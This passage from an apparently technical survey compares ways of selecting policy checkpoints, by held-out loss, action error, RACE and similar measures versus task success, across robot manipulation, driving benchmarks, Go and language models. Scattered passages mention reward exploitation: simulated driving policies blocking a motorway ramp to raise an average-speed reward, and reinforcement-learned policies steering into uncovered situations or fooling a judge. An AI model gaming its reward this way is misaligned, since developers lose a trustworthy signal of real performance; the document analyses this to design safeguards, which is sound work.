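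One measure was the mean squared action error on the demonstrations. Another was the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visited and the states the demonstrator visited, where a state is a full description of the simulated body and objects. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. Suppose a demonstrator passes through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an agent gets stuck at 1 and visits 0, 1, 1 and 1. Two of the agent's points must move, by 1 and by 2, so the average over all four is 0.75. For an agent that never leaves 0, the distance is 1.5.

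State distance did best for all three algorithms. When the simulated developers used it to choose both the algorithm and the settings, the chosen agents scored about as well as the demonstrator in both groups of environments. Action error did worse, although for some combinations of algorithm and environment, the agents chosen with it still reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score. Hussenot and colleagues expected this difference because action error doesn't account for where an action leads.

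Action error also favoured behavioural cloning, which minimises it during training. Cloned agents therefore have an advantage on that measure, but they may not be better at the task. Developers who used action error to choose among the three algorithms got about the same performance as behavioural cloning, even where another algorithm was better. The same bias could affect a comparison between a cloned checkpoint and later checkpoints trained on a reward.

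Two of the algorithms train on a reward constructed from the demonstrations, so the study also allows a rough comparison between choosing by training reward and choosing by agreement. Training reward usually did worse than action error, except with PWIL in the walking and running environments, where the two did about equally well. For adversarial imitation, the researchers attribute this to the classifier, which keeps changing, so rewards from different runs or different times are not on the same scale. The comparison doesn't replace the missing experiment, because this problem is different from exploitation and a reward built from demonstrations is not the kind that developers usually worry about.

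When the developers used state distance, letting them choose earlier versions of a policy almost always helped, unless the final policies had already nearly solved the task. The largest gains were for PWIL in the robot-hand environments. With less reliable measures, including earlier versions sometimes led to a worse choice than considering only the final policies. Using the stopping time that had worked best in other environments was almost always worse than not stopping early.

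Measuring either distance on held-out demonstrations instead of training demonstrations made little difference. The researchers suggest this was because they had 11 or 20 training trajectories but only five held-out ones, which made the training figures less noisy, and because most of the algorithms did not directly minimise the measure used for selection. Their advice to train on all the demonstrations is risky for larger networks that can memorise them. In Cowling's robot experiments, models trained on only 12 demonstrations had the lowest loss on those 12 and the lowest success on the robot, so ranking the amounts of data by training loss gave the reverse of their order by success.

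Some clones scored better than the demonstrator, for example when turning the pen, but the developers found them by comparing the true reward of hundreds of candidates, not by measuring agreement with the demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues call the result an artefact of selection, since an algorithm that only imitates has no reason to surpass its demonstrator. Still, the clones show that variation between runs alone can produce a policy better than its reference.

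Measuring state distance requires running every candidate. This takes little effort in simulation, but on a physical robot it takes much of the time that selection from recordings is meant to save. It still has some advantage over counting successes, because nobody has to define or judge success. A robot with cameras would also first need a way to convert its images into numbers with meaningful distances between them, whereas the simulated states were short lists of positions and speeds.

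### When the lowest loss picks a failing policy

Choosing checkpoints by their loss on held-out demonstrations failed badly in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the study that introduced robomimic. Two of the simulated tasks were Square, in which an arm places a square nut on a rod, and Transport, in which two arms clear a bin and pass a hammer from one to the other. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task. The researchers used behavioral cloning to train policies with a memory of recent observations, saved 30 or 40 checkpoints in each run, and tested each one 50 times.

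The table gives average success rates over three runs, with a tenth of the demonstrations held out.

| Task and input | Lowest held-out loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | 7.3% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Square, camera images | 35.3% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Transport, object positions | 4.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| Transport, camera images | 0.0% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

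Holding out more data didn't help. When the researchers held out 30% of the demonstrations and used object positions as input, the best policy on Square succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the policy with the lowest loss on the held-out demonstrations succeeded 2.7% of the time. On Transport, the success rates were 64.0% and 0.7%. The loss was usually lowest between epochs 100 and 300 (an epoch is a fixed amount of training), but the best checkpoints came much later. In many runs, the loss and the success rate rose together.

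The figures for the best checkpoint are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose it using the same 50 trials that they report. If 20 checkpoints each had a true success rate of 74%, the best would score about 86% in 50 trials. Luck could therefore explain most of the difference between the last and best checkpoints on Square, but not a drop from 74% to 7%. Keeping the last checkpoint was far better than choosing by loss in all four rows.

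Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the training objective and success at the task. Part of that mismatch is probably the policy's confidence, which affects negative log-likelihood, the usual loss for policies that predict a distribution over actions. Suppose an early checkpoint predicts a position 10 mm from the demonstrated one, with a standard deviation of 10 mm. A later checkpoint's prediction is only 8 mm away, but its standard deviation is 2 mm. For a normal distribution, the later checkpoint's loss is 5.9 higher, even though its prediction is closer, because it is too confident. When the researchers ran the policies, they replaced the learned standard deviations with a tiny fixed value, so the confidence that had raised the loss didn't affect the robot's actions.

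In these experiments, a gate that accepted only checkpoints whose loss was close to the lowest in the run would have passed the early, unsuccessful policies and rejected the later ones that worked.

### Four kinds of policy on a real arm

Cowling compared held-out error with success on a physical robot. The arm had to pick up a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. The policies were ACT, which predicts a sequence of actions directly; Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by removing noise in steps; and SmolVLA and π0.5, which start from pretrained models that process images and language. Each learned from 12 to 200 demonstrations, with another 25 held out. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on demonstrations without the idle period before the operator moved. The comparison covers 82 checkpoints and 930 attempts on the robot.

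Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with lower action error tended to have higher success rates. But both measures improve with more demonstrations, so they would be correlated even if action error had no other connection to success. To estimate the size of that correlation, Cowling simulated the robot results thousands of times, giving each checkpoint the average success rate for its number of demonstrations. He also calculated the correlation among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations. A negative correlation means that checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often.

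| Policy | Observed correlation | Expected from the number of demonstrations | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Action error predicted success about as well as the number of demonstrations did, and a developer already knows that number. None of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Most checkpoints had only ten attempts on the robot, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship.

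Across different kinds of policy, the expected order was almost completely reversed, and policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. Among the models trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Part of the reversal comes from averaging the errors over different numbers of future steps, 24 for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT. That can't explain the difference between SmolVLA and π0.5, whose errors were both averaged over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

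Almost all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its rest position. This was the most common failure in the study, ending 96% of attempts by untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% by SmolVLA, but none by ACT or π0.5. When the arm did move, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often (71% and 73%).

For SmolVLA, held-out action error correlated only weakly with whether the arm started (ρ = −0.18), but strongly with success among the attempts in which the arm started (ρ = −0.81). Demonstrations seem to contain useful information about how well a policy performs the task once it has started. But the second correlation includes models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data may account for much of it.

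The idle frames at the start of a demonstration may even favour a policy that never starts, because the recorded action in those frames is to hold still. In matched comparisons, removing idle frames from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while its held-out scores became slightly worse. Cowling also removed the idle frames from the held-out demonstrations, so the scores before and after trimming are not strictly comparable, but neither suggested such a large improvement.

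The study also shows that two common measures, held-out loss and action error, can rank the same checkpoints differently. During training, the held-out loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA rose to two to five times its first recorded value, while their action error stayed about level or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the policy removes noise, not the action the robot takes. In all 15 combinations of policy and amount of data, loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training. Stopping there would have left action error up to 41% higher than at the end.

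Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether action error would have picked a good checkpoint within a run. He cites an earlier community experiment in which ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by only 2%. A policy may therefore still be improving when its held-out scores are nearly flat.

### Scoring only the critical moments

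Later work has tried to get more information from the same recordings. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that some parts of a task matter much more than others. To move a bottle, a gripper must line up closely with it before grasping, but can then carry it along many different paths. Carrying takes longer and varies more, so it contributes most of the average error but very little information about success.

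Their measure includes only the short intervals in which precision matters. A model that can interpret video marks these intervals in each held-out demonstration according to written criteria, such as contact with an object or alignment near a target. Before scoring the policy's predictions, the researchers process them as the robot would. For example, if the robot averages several overlapping predictions before it moves, they score the average.

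Finally, the comparison ignores small differences in timing. Suppose the demonstrator's gripper command over four steps is 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means closed, and the policy predicts 0, 1, 1, 1. A step-by-step comparison counts one action in four as wrong. If each prediction can also match the demonstrator's action at a neighbouring step, with the order preserved, the error is zero. The maximum shift is adjustable, and setting it too large would hide real mistakes.

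Huang and colleagues tested the measure in simulation on 27 policies that differed in design, size, training data and training time. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error (−1 is ideal). Dividing errors by the size of the movement improved only slightly on ordinary error, so the gain from critical intervals is not only due to movements being smaller there. The researchers also report consistent results from four tasks on a real arm.

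The improvement was largest where ordinary error was misleading. Among five policies trained on 20% to 100% of the data, the correlation between ordinary error and success was +0.90, so policies with higher error usually succeeded more often. With critical intervals, the correlation was −0.70. This also conflicts with Cowling's results, where more demonstrations reliably lowered action error. Which policies ordinary error misjudges seems to depend on the tasks and the kind of data.

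The study gives no reason to prefer critical intervals for choosing a checkpoint within a run. Five of the policies were checkpoints from between 20,000 and 100,000 training steps, and ordinary error and the new measure both ranked them perfectly. This was an easy test because the checkpoints were saved so far apart. A developer would more often have to choose among a dozen or more checkpoints with similar success rates.

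The measure worked less well on tasks absent from the training data. Its correlation with success there was −0.69, still stronger than the −0.36 for ordinary error. Many policies almost never succeeded on these tasks, which left little difference in success for any measure to predict.

### RACE: tolerances and a running product

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, designed a measure specifically for choosing checkpoints. It gives no credit for copying a demonstrator more closely than other successful demonstrations would justify, and it gives less weight to everything that follows a serious mistake. The score uses only held-out trajectories that ended in success, and the calculation has five steps:

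1. At each recorded moment, compare the policy's next few actions with the recorded ones. Measure separate groups of quantities, such as position and rotation, separately, because centimetres and degrees are not comparable. Within each group, average only the larger half of the differences, so that a brief large error remains visible. Call the result the deviation, δ.
2. Find the most similar moments in the held-out trajectories, using the camera images and the robot's joint readings. Measure how much the recorded actions at these moments differ from one another, and take a chosen percentile of the differences as the tolerance, η. The tolerance is small where successful demonstrations agree, as they often do when placing an object, and larger where they vary.
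3. Give each group a score of 1 if the deviation is within the tolerance. Otherwise the score is exp(1 − δ/η), so a deviation of twice the tolerance scores 0.37 and one of three times scores 0.14.
4. Combine the groups into one score for the moment, with more weight on the lower scores. Two groups that score 1 and 0.14 give 0.48, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57.
5. Multiply the scores together as the trajectory proceeds. The trajectory's score is the average of this running product, and the checkpoint's score is the average over trajectories.

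In an invented example, a robot moves towards a cup, grasps it and carries it away. Demonstrators vary by up to 4 cm while moving and up to 1 cm while grasping.

| Moment | Tolerance | Policy A: deviation | Policy A: score | Policy A: running product | Policy B: deviation | Policy B: score | Policy B: running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 4 cm | 1 cm | 1 | 1 | 4 cm | 1 | 1 |
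| Grasp | 1 cm | 3 cm | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 4 cm | 1 cm | 1 | 0.14 | 4 cm | 1 | 1 |

Policy A has a lower mean squared error than Policy B (3.7 versus 11), but it probably misses the cup. Its RACE score is 0.42, while Policy B's is a perfect 1. A simple average of the three scores would have given Policy A 0.71, because the average would have included full credit for carrying a cup that the policy may never have picked up.

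Kim and colleagues tested the measure on eight simulated tasks for robots with two arms. For each task they trained ten policies from different random seeds, saved 12 checkpoints of each, and ran every checkpoint 200 times. This is a direct test of checkpoint selection within a run. With only ten held-out demonstrations, the rank correlation between RACE and success averaged 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.92. Validation loss averaged 0.52, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.93, and squared action error averaged −0.22. (Kim and colleagues reverse the sign for losses and errors, so that positive is good for every measure.)

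The interval for validation loss is wide because its results differed sharply between tasks. On six tasks, its correlation with success averaged 0.91, slightly better than RACE's 0.87. On the other two, sorting cans and operating a coffee machine, it was −0.89 and −0.40, while RACE's correlations were 0.82 and 0.59. The main advantage of RACE over loss was therefore that it avoided severe failures, which is valuable because a developer doesn't know beforehand which kind of task they have.

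The same results make it hard to recommend either loss or action error in general. Cowling advises against using the loss of diffusion and similar policies to decide when to stop training, because their action error often improves as the loss gets worse. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, which used such policies, loss ranked the checkpoints better than squared action error on six of the eight tasks. Cowling did not run the intermediate checkpoints on his robot, so his recommendation is a weaker basis for choosing a checkpoint within a run than the simulated success rates.

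On real robots, Kim and colleagues ran ten checkpoints 30 times on each of six tasks, for 1,800 attempts. On the three tasks that used a diffusion policy, validation loss and squared action error ranked the checkpoints largely backwards. On the other three, which used π0.5, all the measures had some success. RACE did best in both groups. Each task had 20 demonstrations for training and 30 held out for selection, and few developers would divide 50 demonstrations that way. Moving some of the 30 into training might have improved the policies more than the selection did.

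Another experiment tested whether the RACE score reflects the consequences of action errors. The researchers added noise to one policy's actions in two ways, either a little throughout the task or more when the robot aligns a lid with a box. Both changed mean squared error by about 2.5%. Noise throughout the task lowered success by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%, while noise during alignment lowered success by 40 points and the score by 53%.

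The running product contributes less to the results than the tolerances do. On four of the simulated tasks, replacing the product with a simple average lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.63, while using one fixed tolerance for every situation lowered it to 0.42. These figures have wide intervals, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from knowing where demonstrators agree.

### How much depends on the settings

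The headline figures use settings chosen separately for each task, such as the number of similar moments to compare and the percentile that defines the tolerance. When Kim and colleagues used the same settings for all eight tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.69. It was 0.75 when only the number of similar moments varied by task. These averages combine held-out demonstrations with two other kinds of reference trajectory, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.83 for demonstrations alone.

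The paper calls the task-specific settings "tuned" but doesn't explain what the researchers tuned them against. If they used the success rates of the checkpoints they were ranking, overfitting would inflate the higher figures, and the tuning would require the robot trials that the method is meant to avoid. For someone with a new task, the shared-settings figure of 0.69 is the safer expectation. That is still clearly better than validation loss, which averages about zero over the same mix of references.

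The two other kinds of reference were successful attempts by another trained policy, with and without added noise. With these references, RACE kept a correlation of 0.78 to 0.79, while the correlation for validation loss fell to −0.10 without noise and −0.47 with it. Successful attempts by a policy could therefore be an easy way to add to a small set of demonstrations, provided someone checks that they succeeded. The figures for attempts without noise may be unreliable, because the paper lists identical RACE results for two different tasks, which looks like a copying error.

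The comparison does not include the simple method of keeping the last checkpoint. Success often rises for much of a training run, so the number of training steps may by itself have a high rank correlation with success. On the robomimic tasks, the last checkpoint was not far behind the best one. The results show that RACE is better than other ways of scoring recordings, but not how much a developer gains by using any of them instead of keeping the last checkpoint.

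Kim and colleagues acknowledge that variation among successful demonstrations is only a proxy for what the task tolerates, and that it can't establish whether a policy would recover from an error. The RACE score ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, so the chosen checkpoint still needs trials. Their results support using the score to make a shortlist. In simulation, the highest-scoring checkpoint was the best of the 12 in 44% of runs, but the best checkpoint was among the five highest-scoring in 95% of runs. Testing those five on the robot would take fewer than half as many trials as testing all 12.

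### The off-manifold norm, and how the measures compare

Kim and colleagues also tested the off-manifold norm, which Chaoyi Pan and others had proposed in an earlier paper. It uses the actions that the demonstrators chose in the recorded situations most similar to the current one. All weighted sums of these actions form a flat space, such as a plane. The norm is the distance from the policy's action to the nearest point in that space.

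For example, suppose the demonstrators in similar situations slid an object across a table in several directions, always at the same height, so their actions span a horizontal plane. A policy that slides the object along a new horizontal path has an error of zero, while one that also moves the gripper down by 2 cm has an error of 2 cm. This avoids penalising a policy for choosing a different route. But the weights can be negative or very large, so a policy that slides the object the wrong way, or ten times too far, also has an error of zero.

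The next table compares the three measures, with signs adjusted so that 1 is ideal.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Effect of an early mistake on later steps | Correlation with success | Simpler measure in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Interval MSE | Errors outside the marked intervals, and small shifts in timing | None | 0.87, across 27 policies | 0.61, squared error |
| Off-manifold norm | Errors in directions that nearby demonstrations span | None | 0.60, within runs | 0.52, validation loss |
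| RACE | Errors within the spread of nearby demonstrations | Reduces their weight | 0.83, within runs | 0.52, validation loss |

The figures for RACE and the off-manifold norm come from the same checkpoints and demonstrations, so they are comparable. On the real diffusion policies, the norm separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest but hardly distinguished between the later ones, where a developer would most need help. Critical Interval MSE has not been compared directly with either. Its figure comes from policies that differed widely in design and data, and such policies may be easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints.

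The critical-interval method uses a model to identify which moments matter, and it can be right even with few demonstrations. RACE infers this from variation among demonstrations, so it needs several that pass through similar situations. If every demonstrator happened to carry the cup along one path, RACE would treat that path as a strict requirement. A developer could in principle combine the methods by applying tolerances only inside the critical intervals, but neither paper tests this.

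### Which failures a better measure can repair

If a new measure ranks policies correctly on the same demonstrations where an old one ranked them incorrectly, the fault was in the old measure. Can sorting is a clear example, since the same ten trajectories gave a correlation of −0.89 with validation loss and 0.82 with RACE. Other faults of this kind include averaging over unimportant moments, requiring exact timing, and scoring the removal of noise instead of the final action. Comparing policies over different numbers of future steps is also a fault in the measure, and developers could avoid it by scoring every policy over the same number of steps.

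No measure calculated on recorded situations can reliably distinguish two policies that respond almost identically to all of them but behave differently elsewhere. Four of Cowling's SmolVLA models came close to this case. They were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, and their action errors were within about 1% of each other. But in ten attempts with each model, the arm started 2, 3, 6 and 10 times.

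Developers can partly fix the problem of policies that never start moving, because the recordings include an arm at rest. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. This check would ignore the recorded action, which at that moment is to wait, and rely on the developer's knowledge that waiting forever is a failure. Nobody has yet tested whether the check predicts how often a robot starts. It would also catch only this failure, and developers would have to think of checks for other failures themselves.

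Part of the problem was that Cowling recorded the demonstrations in brighter light than he used for most of the robot trials. Fixing this requires new recordings rather than a new measure. In a separate test with more light, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. Held-out demonstrations from the brighter sessions could not reveal this sensitivity to light, but demonstrations recorded in the dim room might have.

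Recovery from mistakes is the hardest case. Successful demonstrations rarely show what to do after dropping a cup, so they leave out the situations in which small errors compound. RACE gives less weight to later steps after a large deviation, which discounts unreliable evidence but doesn't show what the policy would do next. Finding that out requires running the policy, as Hussenot and colleagues did to measure state distance.

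Reinforcement learning is likely to make these remaining failures more common, because a policy trained on a reward may learn to enter situations the demonstrations don't cover whenever doing so increases its reward. A policy trained by imitation usually enters them by accident.

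## Driving systems and Go programs compared with human behaviour

Most of the robot policies in the previous section learned a single short task. The driving systems and Go programs in this section are larger. Separate teams built them for harder tasks and tested them on shared benchmarks or against each other, so researchers can compare the published results to see whether the systems that behave most like the reference also perform best.

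These comparisons can't show that agreement causes good performance, because the systems also differ in network size, sensors and training data. A correlation among finished systems also may not hold among neighbouring checkpoints, and it may weaken once developers start selecting checkpoints by agreement.

### Two scores for a driver

Displacement error is the average distance between the positions a policy plans for the next few seconds and the positions the reference car reached. It is an action error in which the action is a planned path. Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, compares positions every half-second for two seconds. If the planned car is 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres behind the reference car at those four times, the error is 1.25 metres. A plan that drifts sideways by the same distances has the same error, although it may hit a vehicle in the next lane, while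 the first plan is only a little slow.

The driving score is a closed-loop measure, meaning that the policy drives in the simulator and other cars respond to it. For each route, the evaluator multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty for every infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, then averages over all routes. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 for that route.

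The reference driver can be a program. According to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the Bench2Drive recordings come from Think2Drive, an expert driving program. Displacement error on that benchmark therefore measures agreement with a trusted policy, while other benchmarks use recordings of human drivers.

### Published systems compared

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected other teams' published results. Across seven systems with both a displacement error and a driving score, they found a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two (p = 0.43), which is not distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest score.

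A negative correlation here favours agreement, but seven systems are too few to establish even the sign. The values printed in the paper give about −0.14 instead of −0.36, and leaving out TCP, which has by far the largest error, gives +0.37. With seven systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

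The researchers then tested a score from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving. NAVSIM simulates the car following its planned path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12,

where N is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, D for staying on the drivable area, T for keeping a safe time from any collision, C for comfort and P for progress along the route. Each is at most 1. For eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the driving score was 0.90 (p = 0.002).

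This is not evidence for selection by agreement, because the formula measures rule-keeping and progress rather than comparing the planned path with the human driver's. That makes the formula closer to a well-designed training reward, and Guo and colleagues do use it in training. Part of their system learns to predict the score of each candidate path and picks the path with the highest prediction.

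The figure of 0.90 is also imprecise. With eight systems, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to nearly 1. Wang and colleagues note that a single system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and some neighbouring systems in their ranking are less than 3 points apart. The two correlations also do not compare the measures fairly, because only three systems appear in both groups and the driving scores for the two groups follow different rules on slow driving.

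Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the strongest correlation with the driving score (0.83), and avoiding collisions had the weakest of the four reported (0.45). All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding collisions, which left little variation from which to predict driving scores. SafeDrive was the best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but ranked only fifth on driving score. The researchers attribute this to its caution, which they say brought penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the driving scores in this comparison leave out those penalties and allow more time, so slowness probably explains less of the result than they suggest.

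### Versions of the same system

Comparisons between versions of one system are more relevant to checkpoint selection. Guo and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints of iPad, sampled at random from two versions of the model after the tenth epoch. The model had stabilised by then, so the sample excluded barely trained policies, which would be easy to tell apart from finished ones.

They report a negative correlation between displacement error and closed-loop performance. Taken literally, this favours choosing checkpoints by agreement, because those closer to the reference tended to drive better. But they list the result among measures such as collision avoidance and comfort, where a negative correlation means that checkpoints with better scores drove worse. They may therefore have reversed the sign of displacement error so that higher values are better, in which case the result would be evidence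 against choosing by agreement. The result can't support either side until someone confirms the sign.

Another of their results supports a form of agreement more clearly. Their progress measure divides the distance the planned car covers along the expert's path by the distance the expert covered, and takes the reciprocal if the ratio exceeds 1. A plan that goes 20% further than the expert scores 0.83, the same as one that falls 17% short. A plan must also avoid collisions and stay on the road. This measure correlated positively with closed-loop performance, so these checkpoints tended to perform better when their plans came closer to the expert's distance.

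Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested selection directly in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 models to predict an automated expert's steering in CARLA and evaluated each at 11 points during training. Among the half of the results with the lowest squared steering error, the absolute correlation between that error and the success rate was only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trials.

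The researchers then imitated a developer choosing one training option at a time, such as the amount of data or the depth of the network, in two simulated towns. The model with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of 12 choices, while guessing would have found the best model in about five. They also measured how often each model's steering error exceeded 10% of the expert's steering angle. The model with the lowest rate drove best in 10 of the 12 choices. On average, the models chosen by squared error had a success rate 7 percentage points below the best available, compared with 2 points for those chosen by the threshold measure. Each success rate rests on only 25 trials, so some models may have ranked first by chance.

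The thresholded measure did less well in a later test, where its correlation with the driving score was 0.56. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 variants of one driving system, including checkpoints saved every ten epochs, on longer and busier routes. The best measure they found had a correlation of 0.69. It gives more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain, which they estimate by switching off random parts of the network several times and measuring how much its predictions vary. They adjusted the weights in the measure's formula to improve it, so the 0.69 may be somewhat optimistic. They also deliberately impaired some of the 82 variants by switching off parts of the network during the test, which probably made the set easier to rank than a set of ordinary checkpoints.

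The most favourable evidence comes from models that differ mainly in scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one simple design with increasing amounts of computation. As computation increased, accuracy on recorded driving improved and closed-loop failures fell, so the researchers suggest that accuracy on recorded driving can stand in for closed-loop performance. But computation improved both measures, as the number of demonstrations did in Cowling's robot experiments, so the result doesn't show that recorded driving can distinguish between two models trained with the same amount of computation.

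### Why recorded driving can mislead

As with the phone agents, agreement with a recording penalises valid alternatives. If the recorded driver waited for a gap in traffic, a policy that safely takes an earlier one counts as wrong. The error also depends on how far the policy departs from the recording, not on the consequences. Aich and colleagues note that moving into the lane on the left or the right of a motorway can produce the same error even if one lane is empty and the other holds a car.

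Recordings also leave out how other people would react. If the policy cuts in front of a car, the driver behind may brake or swerve, but the recorded driver carries on as before. This affects NAVSIM too, despite its simulated car. Wang and colleagues expect the missing reactions to make aggressive driving look safer than it is. They also expect drivers who keep away from everyone to get too much credit, since in real traffic such a driver may never find a way through.

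Small errors can also build up over a long route, as they do for robots. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

Choosing better recordings can reduce some of these problems. About three-quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, show simple straight driving. Guo and colleagues point out that AD-MLP, a planner that ignores the cameras, does exceptionally well there. On Bench2Drive it succeeded on none of the 220 routes, and its displacement error of 3.64 metres was the largest of any system in their comparison. The harder recordings therefore revealed a fault that the same kind of measure had missed on nuScenes.

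Codevilla and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to either side, which also tested the model's steering on views it would meet after turning off course. This raised the correlation between squared error and success from 0.39 to 0.77, more than any change to the error formula did. The expert still supplied all the correct actions, but the selection set now covered situations closer to the policy's own mistakes.

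### A Go program that departed from human play

In Go, a policy can agree less with experts because it plays better than they do. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

DeepMind (2017) describes the training as a loop. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses these suggestions to look ahead and choose a move that is usually stronger than the network's first suggestion. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winners. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

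Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves, so that they could measure the value of human data. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, overtook it in playing strength within about 24 hours. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play" (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

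A developer who chose between these two networks by their agreement with professionals would have picked the weaker player, and a gate set at the human-trained network's match rate would have rejected the stronger one. This is the clearest known case in which selection by agreement discards a better policy. More human games would not have helped, because the measure was accurate and the self-play network did play less like a professional.

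However, this comparison is between two training methods, not between checkpoints of one run. Random play rarely matches a professional's move, so the self-play network's agreement with professionals must have risen early in training, while the network was also learning to win. Agreement might have been a reasonable guide to its early checkpoints, but it became misleading once the network could gain strength by playing moves that professionals would not.

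Choosing checkpoints by reward was safe in Go because the rules define winning, which is what the developers want, and there is no separate judge for the program to fool. However, the reward came from games the program played against itself, so it could in principle learn to beat only its own style. Matches against other opponents can check for this. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

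### When to trust the reference over the reward

Go is close to Case B of the invented run. The 37% threshold calculated for that run has a general form. Let p be the chance that a run exploits its reward, L the quality that a gate saves if it does, and G the quality that the gate discards if the run is really improving. The gate does better on average when

p > G / (G + L).

In Go, p was close to zero because the reward was the true objective, and G was large because professionals played far below the best possible level. Both are reasons to choose checkpoints by reward.

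In driving, by contrast, a reward such as average speed is easy to exploit. Policies in the traffic simulations did so by blocking the motorway ramp. Current learned drivers could also improve a lot by driving more like a competent driver. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of difficult traffic event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62% of the time and a planner with hand-written rules 81%. A gate would therefore probably discard little real improvement, so G is small.

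But L depends on how well the gate detects harmful checkpoints, and displacement error may detect few of them. A driving developer with good reason to trust the reference could still gain little from a gate that measures agreement only on easy recordings. Including recordings of turns, near-collisions and recoveries would increase L without requiring a better reference driver.

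## Language models: demonstration loss against judged quality

A recorded drive shows one of several acceptable paths, but a written answer has far more acceptable alternatives because the same content can be worded and ordered in many ways. Developers of language models still often measure agreement word by word, because this requires only reference answers and no judge.

### Scoring a text against a reference answer

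A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. To score a reference answer, the developer shows the model the question and the reference answer so far, notes the probability it gives to the reference's next token, and repeats this to the end. For a question x and a reference answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss of a policy π is

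−(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This is the negative log-likelihood per token, and its average over held-out answers is the validation loss. The model always continues from the reference's earlier words, so the loss, like a test on recorded driving, doesn't measure how well the model continues from its own.

The formula gives every token equal weight, although a few tokens may contain most of the information. Suppose a reference answer has 19 tokens of ordinary wording and one number that the user needs. Checkpoint A gives each wording token a probability of 0.9 and the correct number 0.2. Checkpoint B gives each wording token 0.7 and the correct number 0.9. The loss is 0.18 for A and 0.34 for B, so selecting by loss picks A, which usually gets the number wrong.

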